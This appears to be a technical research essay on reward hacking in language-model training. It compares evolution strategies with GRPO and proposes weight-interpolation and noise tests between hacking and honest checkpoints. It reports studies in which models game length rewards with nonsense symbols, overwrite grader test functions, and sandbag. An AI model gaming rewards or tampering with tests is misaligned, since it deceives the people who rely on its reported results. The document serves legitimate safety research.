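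If two copies receive rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, their scores are 1 and −1, and the update adds α(ε₁ − ε₂)/2. This moves the model towards the better copy and away from the worse one. The program doesn't need to compute a gradient through the network.

Averaged over many draws, the update points in the direction that most increases

J_σ(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)],

the mean reward of the noisy copies. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead increases the expected reward of the model at θ itself. If a small change to the weights destroys an exploit, most noisy copies fail to use it, and the exploit adds little to J_σ.

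### Rewarding short answers

Qiu and colleagues tested whether this difference affects reward hacking. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B to answer briefly, using only two prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, with the reference answer "8", and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can and penguins are birds, with the reference answer "No". The reward was minus the difference in length between the model's answer and the reference, regardless of whether the answer was correct, so any single character earned the full reward for the first prompt.

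They trained with GRPO at several strengths of the KL penalty, and with evolution strategies without any penalty. Each setting had four runs of 1,000 rounds. They tested on eight new questions, such as what the capital of France is. The table shows the reward (higher is better) and the KL divergence, which measures how far the outputs had moved from the original model's. The ranges are standard deviations across runs.

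| Training | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | in some cases |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | in some cases |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | no |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | no |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | no |
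| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | no |

With no KL penalty or a weak one, GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by producing short answers made of nonsense symbols. Stronger penalties prevented this. Evolution strategies never hacked the reward, even though they reached a similar reward without a KL penalty. Their results also varied much less from run to run.

The experiment is small, however. Qiu and colleagues do not report how many GRPO runs hacked, and they excluded the models that hacked from the averages. This may be why GRPO without a penalty appears to have moved less from the original model than GRPO with one. The two settings for evolution strategies in the table cover eight runs. If each run had a 25 per cent chance of hacking, there would still be about a one in ten chance that none of the eight hacked. The experiment also used two training prompts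 and one very crude reward, so the result may not carry over to richer tasks.

### Later comparisons

The advantages of evolution strategies over GRPO look less general now that researchers have compared the two on other tasks. Qiu and colleagues had reported much higher accuracy on Countdown with evolution strategies for every model they tried. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, using two small models on four mathematics and reasoning tasks, and GRPO scored higher in seven of eight cases. Most gaps were about four points or less, but on Countdown with a 1-billion-weight Llama model, GRPO reached 37.6 per cent and evolution strategies 15.2 per cent.

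Evolution strategies also damaged existing skills. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy on Countdown levelled off after about 200 rounds. Further training lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, by roughly 10 per cent from its best value, while the score stayed stable under GRPO.

The low KL divergence also depends on the task. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on four tasks in turn, using either evolution strategies or GRPO without a KL penalty. After the first task, evolution strategies had moved the model's outputs on that task by 0.21, compared with 0.38 for GRPO. But training next on mathematics moved its answers to chemistry questions by an average of 0.62 with evolution strategies and only 0.01 with GRPO. Evolution strategies still matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy on single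 tasks.

The reason for the side effects seems to be that most of the movement is random. With only 30 copies, the update contains a large random component in directions that do not affect the reward, and nothing pulls the weights back. On flat ground, the squared distance from the start after T rounds with N copies should be about

α²Td/N.

For α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and d = 4 billion, this gives a distance of about 87. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.28 after the first task, compared with 1.00 for GRPO. A noisy copy at their σ of 0.0015 lies about 95 units from the original, so 100 rounds of training moved the model almost as far as one draw of noise does.

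Despite this distance, the line between the two trained models had no significant barrier. Hoy and colleagues tested three intermediate models at each stage of training, and accuracy changed smoothly. Barriers usually grow with the square of the distance, but here nearly all of the distance lies in directions where the reward is flat. If an evolution strategy had trained either an exploiting checkpoint or the honest one it is compared with, distance alone would therefore be a poor guide to the barrier between them.

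These two studies weaken the claim that evolution strategies keep a model close to its original behaviour. Neither measured reward hacking, so they don't test Qiu and colleagues' claim about exploits.

### The arithmetic of averaging

Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies resist hacking because exploits are rarely surrounded by good solutions. Deng and colleagues similarly interpret the work on gradient regularisation as evidence that exploits are associated with sharp minima and that smoothing can help.

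Suppose the reward near some set of weights is a Gaussian peak of height h and width w in d dimensions,

R(θ) = h · exp(−r²/2w²),

where r is the distance from the top. Noise moves the model by σεᵢ in each direction i, and averaging exp(−σ²εᵢ²/2w²) over a normal draw εᵢ gives w/√(w² + σ²). The d directions are independent, so their factors multiply, and the average reward of noisy copies of the model at the top is

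h · (w²/(w² + σ²))^(d/2).

In this example, the exploit has height 1.0 and width w, the honest peak has height 0.8 and width 3w, and there are d = 100 directions. At σ = w/10, noise in any single direction reduces the exploit's reward by only half a per cent, but noise in all 100 directions reduces it by 39 per cent.

| Noise σ | Exploit (height 1.0, width w) | Honest peak (height 0.8, width 3w) |
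|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| w/20 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| w/10 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| w/5 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

The exploit has the higher average reward until σ reaches about 0.07w, where the ranking reverses. The result also depends on d, which here is the number of directions in which the reward falls, not the total number of weights. With d = 10 and σ = w/10, the exploit still has the higher average, 0.95 compared with 0.80.

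Training may not reach the honest peak even if that peak has the better average. Averaging a Gaussian peak leaves it in the same place and widens it from w to √(w² + σ²), which is only 1.005w when σ = w/10. A model already on the slope of the exploit will therefore keep climbing it. The reversal can help only while training could still reach either peak. Developers use the final model without noise, so an exploit whose noisy copies average 0.61 still receives the full 1.0 in use.

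Averaging over noisy copies can make a narrow peak less attractive, but evolution strategies can still climb to one, where noise sharply lowers the reward. Dailey and colleagues found cases in which every noisy copy did worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. Suppose the original's reward is 0.70, noise lowers every copy's reward by about 0.20, and the copies' rewards have a standard deviation of 0.03. To beat the original, a copy would have to score nearly seven standard deviations above the copies' mean. But step 3 of the procedure subtracts that mean, which removes the shared loss of 0.20, so the update depends only on the differences between copies. The fragile Sudoku solvers described earlier came from such training.

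### If the exploit is broad

The protection disappears if the exploit is as wide as the honest solution. If both have width w, noise at σ = w/10 reduces the exploit's average to 0.61 and the honest solution's to 0.49, and the exploit stays ahead at every noise level. If the exploit is three times as wide as the honest solution, the averages are 0.95 and 0.49, so averaging more than doubles the exploit's lead, and training on noisy weights would favour cheating.

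The nonsense answers in the short-answer experiment do not look like an especially narrow solution in weight space. The reward depended only on length, so noise that replaced one meaningless symbol with another would not have lowered it. Noise could still have lowered the reward by making the model write more, but that would have affected an honest one-character answer just as much. This makes the averaging explanation less convincing for the exploit it was meant to explain.

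Qiu and colleagues mention another possibility, which concerns how training discovers an exploit. GRPO samples each token at random. With 30 answers to each of two prompts per round, it draws 60,000 answers over 1,000 rounds. A nonsense answer with a probability of one in a thousand would turn up about 60 times, and each time the reward would make it more likely. The copies in an evolution strategy always choose their most likely token, so a nonsense symbol earns nothing until noise makes it some copy's first choice. Evolution strategies might therefore avoid even a broad exploit because they never try it.

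Evolutionary search over programs fits this second account. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to modify programs and keeps the versions that score best. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians who used it, lists reward hacking as a frequent failure. In one user's run, the system defined a new list type and changed what its length meant. Selecting among variants does not by itself prevent reward hacking, because a language model can directly propose clever cheats that random noise in the weights would rarely produce.

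Qiu and colleagues accept that their explanation still needs direct evidence. Starting an evolution strategy from a checkpoint that already writes nonsense could separate the two accounts, because the model would no longer have to discover the exploit. If the hack rate stayed high, averaging alone could not explain why the original runs were free of the hack.

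## How to test an exploit directly, and what the result would show

No published study appears to have applied all three methods (random noise, a straight path and a curved path) to one exploiting and one honest language model. The closest thing to a plan is a 2025 forum comment on *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* (Mia Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a post about a dataset called School of Reward Hacks. The dataset has 1,073 short dialogues in which a user sets a task and explains how they will score the answer, and the assistant gives a poor answer that scores well. For example, a user might ask for a readable summary and say that they will check for short sentences. Four models fine-tuned on these dialogues, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, went on to hack rewards in new settings.

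The commenter proposed connecting the starting model θ₀ to the hacking model θ_H with the line (1−t)θ₀ + tθ_H, then bending the line to keep the loss on ordinary instructions low along the whole path. A tester would measure hacking and general ability along this path. The commenter predicted that hacking would rise smoothly while ability stayed roughly flat, provided that the hacking also survived training on a more balanced dataset, where each reward for including something is matched by a reward for avoiding it. The commenter thought this result would indicate a proxy-seeking region connected to the starting model.

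One of the researchers replied that they were confused about what the experiment was meant to measure. Their confusion is reasonable, because almost any behaviour learned in a short fine-tuning run should give the predicted result.

### Why a smooth change is the default

Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. Models whose weights lay on the line between the two copies wrote about as fluently as the copies did, and their text became steadily more positive closer to the positive copy. Mixing the two copies' logits instead of their weights gave almost the same results.

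Rofin and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the weight changes. If fine-tuning changes the starting weights θ₀ by Δ₁ in one copy and Δ₂ in the other, then any smooth measure of behaviour f is roughly

f(θ₀ + αΔ₁ + βΔ₂) ≈ f(θ₀) + α∇f·Δ₁ + β∇f·Δ₂,

where α and β set how much of each change the tester adds. The approximation holds for film reviews, politeness or cheating alike, as long as the changes are small. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* relies on the same regularity. It subtracts the weight changes of two small fine-tunes with opposite behaviours and uses the difference to make a model less sycophantic.

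A hack rate is a probability, so it cannot follow a straight line even in this simple case. In *Steering RL Training*, a forum report on reward hacking in programming tasks, Qwen3-4B cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09 per cent of its answers before training and cheated in about 79 per cent afterwards. Suppose that a single choice decides whether the model cheats, and that its log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), change evenly along the line, as in the calculation for the code models. The hack rate would then be as follows:

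| t | Hack rate if log-odds change evenly | Blend of the two ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 32% | 59% |
| 1 | 79% | 79% |

At the midpoint the hack rate is 34 points below the blend, although nothing in the model has broken. If hacking earns most of the proxy reward at one end, the proxy reward will show a "barrier" for the same reason. A tester should therefore compare each curve with both the blend and this log-odds forecast.

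A barrier is especially unlikely between the two models the commenter chose, the starting model and a later checkpoint. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* found that the strength of the main direction of change grows almost in proportion to training time, with a straight line explaining over 98 per cent of its variation in most weight matrices. The line between the commenter's two models therefore stays close to the path training took, along which the reward rose. Interpolating between two separately trained models is a harder test.

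### Models to start from

A tester could start without training any models, using the weights that Mia Taylor and colleagues released. The Hugging Face collection *School of reward hacks* (thejaminator, 2025) holds adapters for Qwen3-32B from five hacking runs and five control runs, all from the same starting model. Interpolating between each pair of these ten models gives 25 hacking–control lines, ten hacking–hacking lines and ten control–control lines. Because the lines share endpoints, error bars should come from resampling the ten models, not the 45 lines.

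However, these models learned to hack by imitation, which seems to move weights in different directions from reinforcement learning. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* reports a cosine similarity of only 0.025 between the weight changes from training one model both ways on mathematics. Results from models trained by imitation may not apply to models that discovered an exploit during reinforcement learning.

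*Steering RL Training* provides a way to train well-matched pairs of models with reinforcement learning. The model solves LeetCode problems, and the grader checks its answers by calling run_tests(), a function the model can overwrite in only one of the environment's two versions. Every run with this loophole ended in hacking, usually after 80 to 100 steps, while models trained without it hacked about 0 per cent of the time. The environment is public, and a run takes about three hours on four H200 processors, so a tester can train as many pairs as the experiment needs.

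Some checkpoints of larger models are on Hugging Face, from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of 7 to 120 billion weights on programming contests with three known loopholes. In one setting, they first fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 invented documents that describe the hacks. Both Olmo models then learned to hack in both of their runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did. For comparison, Golechha and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with the loopholes disabled. In another setting, one 32-billion-weight model learned to hack and later stopped, which would allow interpolation from honest to exploiting weights and back within a single run.

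In other set-ups, the two models can easily differ in more than the exploit. *Countdown-Code* found that if as little as 1 per cent of the example solutions in fine-tuning contain cheating, the cheating resurfaces in later reinforcement learning. When the cheating examples were filtered out, the hack rate was near zero. This is an easy way to make both kinds of model, but they begin reinforcement learning from different weights. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) repeated its hacking runs three times per model but trained only one control for each, on bug-fixing tasks with protected tests. An honest–honest line needs two controls, and if a control were trained on different tasks from the hacking runs, it would be unclear whether a barrier came from the tasks or the exploit.

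The tester also needs a rule for what counts as an exploiting checkpoint. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a model as reward hacking if its hacks outnumber its correct answers, or if its correctness has fallen below half of the starting model's. For a path test it is better to keep the two cases separate, because a line to a model that has degenerated without learning an exploit would not provide evidence about exploits.

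### The pairs and the distances between them

A barrier between a hacking and an honest model is hard to interpret without knowing how high the barriers are between two hacking models and between two honest ones. The tester should also interpolate between each model and the starting model, and should compare pairs from the same run as well as pairs from separate runs. In the LeetCode environment, a same-run pair could be the checkpoints at steps 60 and 200, before and after the change to hacking. The control would be the checkpoints at the same steps in a run without the loophole.

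Barriers grow with the square of the distance, so unequal updates distort the comparison. Suppose that training moves every hacking model by a length a and every honest model by a length b, and that the updates are all at right angles. The squared distances are then

- 2a² between two hacking models;
- 2b² between two honest models;
- a² + b² between a hacking model and an honest one.

The last is exactly the average of the other two, so if the curvature is similar everywhere, the barrier between a hacking and an honest model should be about the average of the two control barriers. Only a clearly higher barrier suggests that the two strategies mix badly.

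Updates from separate runs can be nearly perpendicular just because the runs started from different random matrices. Most of these experiments train LoRA adapters, whose weight change is a product BA in which A starts out random. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, the main directions of change in two runs with different seeds had a similarity of 0.99 on the output side, which B controls, but only 0.07 on the input side, which A controls. The similarity of the full directions is the product of these numbers, about 0.07. Giving both models the same initial A removes this source of distance. The learning rate also changed the direction, so both models should use the same one.

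With adapters, the tester must also average the products BA rather than the factors B and A. Averaging the factors can distort the product, as it did for the query and key matrices of attention heads, and any resulting barrier would be an artefact of the averaging.

Rounding can have a similar effect. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, where values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. That gap is 0.6 per cent of the weight, while reinforcement learning typically changes weights by 0.03 to 0.3 per cent. The points on a path could round to the same few values, so the averaging and the evaluation should use 32-bit numbers.

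### What to measure at each point

At every point on a path, the model should answer the same problems twice, once with the loophole open and once with it closed. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) does this for whole models, measuring the hack rate when the model can overwrite the grader and coding ability when it cannot. The open condition gives the proxy reward, the true reward and the hack rate from the same answers. The closed condition distinguishes a model that can no longer solve the problems from one that still can but cheats when the loophole is open. A benchmark unrelated to the training tasks shows whether the model has kept its general ability.

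Failed attempts to cheat should be counted separately. In *Steering RL Training*, the trained model hacked in 79 per cent of its answers, and in another 14 per cent it gave a correct solution but also overwrote the test function. Mia Taylor and colleagues found an even wider gap between attempts and successes. Their fine-tuned model tried to cheat in 94 per cent of chess games, but when they told it outright to hack, its success rate was 8 per cent, compared with 27 per cent before fine-tuning. If a model halfway along a path earns little reward, the count of attempts shows whether it has stopped attempting the exploit or is attempting it and failing. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), which trained four Qwen coding models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights, also reports hacks, proxy passes and true passes separately.

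Exploits may be very rare near the honest end. If one answer in a thousand is an exploit, a tester needs about 3,000 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried a shortcut that starts the model's reasoning with text that encourages cheating and then corrects for how unlikely that text was. On the earliest checkpoint, the shortcut gave an exploit rate of 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000, from two exploits in roughly 10,000 answers. The early exploits mostly followed innocent-looking reasoning, which the shortcut never sampled. Searching the reasoning for words like "cheat" would also have missed most of them, so testers should identify exploits by what the submitted program does.

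Testing one line with 4,000 answers at each of 21 points takes 84,000 answers, more than the 51,200 produced by a training run of 200 steps with 256 answers per step. A tester could begin with 500 answers at each of 11 points and add more where a curve bends. The lowest of many noisy points will look lower than its true value, so the tester should measure a suspected barrier again on fresh problems.

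### Noise scaled to the update

The tester should scale the noise to the length of the training update. For the 7-billion-weight model in the earlier example, an update might have a length of 3. Random noise of the same length changes each weight by only about 0.00004. Qwen 2.5 7B tolerated about 40 times that amount before its basic skills declined, so noise as long as the update may have no effect. The tester should start with noise of that length and increase it until general ability falls, recording the hack rate and the honest solve rate at each level.

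Noise in the adapter alone, which Jang and colleagues used on their sandbagging model, is a more sensitive test. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* used it to compare two solutions to one task, which makes it the closest existing model for this part of the design. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. With ordinary training, the model gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and harmful answers to about 40 per cent of general ones. Adding a penalty for changing its behaviour on other topics produced a narrow version, which gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no harmful general answers. They then replaced each trained vector or matrix x with

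x′ = √(1−ε²)·x + ε·y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, the total length stays the same. At ε = 0.6, the model keeps 80 per cent of x and gains noise 60 per cent as long.

As noise increased, the training loss rose faster for the narrow version in all three kinds of fine-tuning tested. The general version had reached a lower loss with a shorter update. Because the noise was set as a share of the update's length, it was probably smaller in absolute terms for the general version, which may explain part of that version's advantage. A test of exploits should report both the relative and the absolute size of the noise.

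If an exploit vanishes suddenly when noise is added to its adapter, that may not be specific to exploits. *Adapters as Data* (2026) added noise to image-generator adapters that each stored one person's face. The faces survived small amounts of noise and then broke down abruptly, and at the highest level they had all turned into a texture. The test therefore also needs an honest adapter of the same size and training length for comparison.

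### What to train the curve on

A curved path depends on the objective used to train its middle, so a report should state that objective. The commenter suggested keeping the loss on ordinary instructions low. This keeps the models in the middle fluent but doesn't train them to earn either reward, so the path could pass through models that neither solve the problems nor cheat successfully.

A more direct test of the connection is to train the bend on the proxy reward, using the same kind of search that Garipov and colleagues used for image classifiers. However, this may just train another reward-exploiting model in the middle. A second curve, trained on the true reward, shows whether the middle models can keep solving problems about as often as a blend of the two ends. Both curves should get the same number of steps as the searches between control pairs, and their scores should come from problems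 that the search did not use.

### An invented example

Suppose a tester trains two copies of one model for 200 steps, one with the loophole open and one with it closed, then evaluates both with the loophole open. The figures below are invented, and each row gives the outcomes of 100 answers. The forecast averages the two trained models' log-odds between the three outcomes, as if a single choice determined the outcome.

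| Model | Solved | Hacked | Failed | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest end | 40 | 1 | 59 | 41 |
| Exploiting end | 10 | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Midpoint, blend | 25 | 40.5 | 34.5 | 65.5 |
| Midpoint, log-odds forecast | 37.6 | 16.8 | 45.6 | 54.4 |
| Midpoint of the line, measured | 22 | 8 | 70 | 30 |
| Midpoint of the curve, measured | 30 | 36 | 34 | 66 |

The midpoint of the line scores 35.5 points lower than the blend. A steady change in log-odds along the line accounts for 11 of those points, leaving about 24 unexplained. The midpoint also scores lower than either end, which is inconsistent with the forecast. General ability is unchanged, but half of the midpoint's failures contain a rewritten test function that crashes, so the model often attempts the exploit and gets it wrong.

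Suppose that the midpoints between two honest models and between two exploiting models fall at most 4 points below their forecasts, and that random noise half as long as the line lowers the exploiting model's score by only 2 points. Neither distance nor general fragility then explains the drop, so it comes from mixing the honest and exploiting strategies. The curve, trained on the proxy reward, stays within 3 points of the blend everywhere. In this example, the curve therefore connects the exploit to honest behaviour, though plain averaging does not.

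### What each outcome would support

| Result | What it supports | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier on the line | The exploit and the honest solution lie in one region | Whether any pair this close together has a barrier |
| A barrier on the line but not on a curve | They are connected, but averaging them fails | The control lines and the log-odds forecast |
| A barrier on every curve tried | The exploit may be isolated | Whether the same search connects the control pairs |
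| A barrier in true reward but not in proxy reward | Hacking replaces honest work faster than the blend does | The solve rate with the loophole closed |
| An abrupt switch in hack rate at flat proxy reward | Two strategies compete, and one takes over at a threshold | Smaller steps in t around the switch |

A flat line is the most likely result for models fine-tuned briefly from the same start. The code models of Zheng and colleagues had one, as did the film-review models, so another would provide little new evidence about exploits. It would be stronger evidence after long training, or if lines of the same length between other pairs had barriers. A flat line would still be useful in practice, because a developer could then lower the hack rate by averaging the exploiting model with an honest one.

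If only the straight line between the two models has a barrier, the averaged model probably begins one strategy and continues with the other, like the agent on the grid that changed direction and missed both rewards. The two models may still lie on one long ridge. A high barrier would be a reason for developers not to average them, but training could still move between them by another route.

A barrier on every curve tried would be the strongest evidence for isolation, but its strength would depend on how thorough the search was. If the search connected 19 of 20 honest pairs and 18 of 20 hacking pairs within 200 steps, but none of 20 mixed pairs (one honest model and one hacking model), the search method would probably not be the cause of the failures. A single failed search would be very weak evidence, and even 20 failures could not rule out a path with more bends.

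A barrier in true reward alone means that the middle models cheat more than a blend of the ends would. In the invented example, a midpoint that solved 10 problems and hacked 55 would earn a proxy reward of 65, almost exactly the same as the blend, although the blend solves 25. Someone who measured only proxy reward would see no barrier. The closed condition then shows whether the midpoint can still solve problems when it cannot cheat. If it solves 40, it has kept the skill but uses the exploit when it is available. If it solves only 10, it has lost the skill.

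The hack rate can also jump while the proxy reward stays flat, provided that the models at both ends of the path earn about the same reward. Some steepness is normal. If a single choice determines whether the model hacks, and the hack rate goes from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent, an even change in log-odds takes it from 10 to 90 per cent within about a third of the path. A jump within a fiftieth of the path would be far steeper. In that case, no reward barrier would separate the two behaviours, and a model just on the honest side of the jump might start to cheat after a very small update.

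### Width, connection and reachability

Neither the width of an exploit nor its connection to honest behaviour determines whether training will reach it from a given start.

Deng and colleagues also tested two training methods that favour flat regions, using their mathematics problems with a loophole. After one pass through the data, the true reward was 0.39 with gradient regularisation and 0.44 with sharpness-aware minimisation, compared with 0.19 for ordinary training. After two passes, it was zero in all three cases. Both methods delayed the exploit, but training still reached it. Either the exploit was not very sharp, or the methods were too weak at the settings used.

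A connection between two solutions also does not determine which way training moves between them. In the experiments in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the direction depended on the training objective. The narrow model returned to giving harmful answers on every topic when training continued without the penalty, and the general model eventually became narrow when trained with it.

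An exploit can also go undiscovered because the model hardly ever tries it. For EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader, and put hints about the flaw in every problem description. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights, varying the exploits, the settings and the number of turns. The models learned to cheat very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

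Inability seems to be only part of the reason. After fine-tuning on examples of 13 exploits, Qwen3-32B found about 35 per cent of 13 unfamiliar ones when asked to look for them, but fewer than 5 per cent when not asked. GPT-OSS 20B found about as many when asked, and used about 25 per cent without being asked. The Qwen model could evidently carry out many exploits that it rarely attempted, and reinforcement learning can reward an exploit only if the model attempts it.

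Training has to cross a plateau to reach such an exploit. As in the earlier example with a single weight, the expected reward has almost no slope while the model hardly ever uses the exploit. No intermediate model has to earn less reward than the starting one, so a path test would find no barrier, even if a year of training never produced the exploit.

EleutherAI later made a Qwen model that does learn to cheat. According to the model card for *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* (2026), the developers trained Qwen3-8B on documents that describe the graders' flaws, then restored its general skills. Its exploit rate when prompted to hack was 2.1 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent for the original. Reinforcement learning on problems rich in three kinds of exploit that it already used made it cheat almost constantly within tens of steps, but training on problem sets where those exploits were scarce did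 not. The runs started from the same weights, so the difference came from how often training rewarded the exploits.

A low starting hack rate does not guarantee that a model will avoid the exploit either. The Qwen3-4B model in *Steering RL Training* began at 0.09 per cent, or about one attempt in every four or five batches of 256 answers, and hacked in every run. *SimHack* (2026), which predicts when hacking will take over a training run, found that the initial rate alone is not a reliable predictor, because what happens during training also matters. A direct test should therefore report the starting model's hack rate, the share of runs that found the exploit, and the number of steps they took to find it, alongside the noise and path results.
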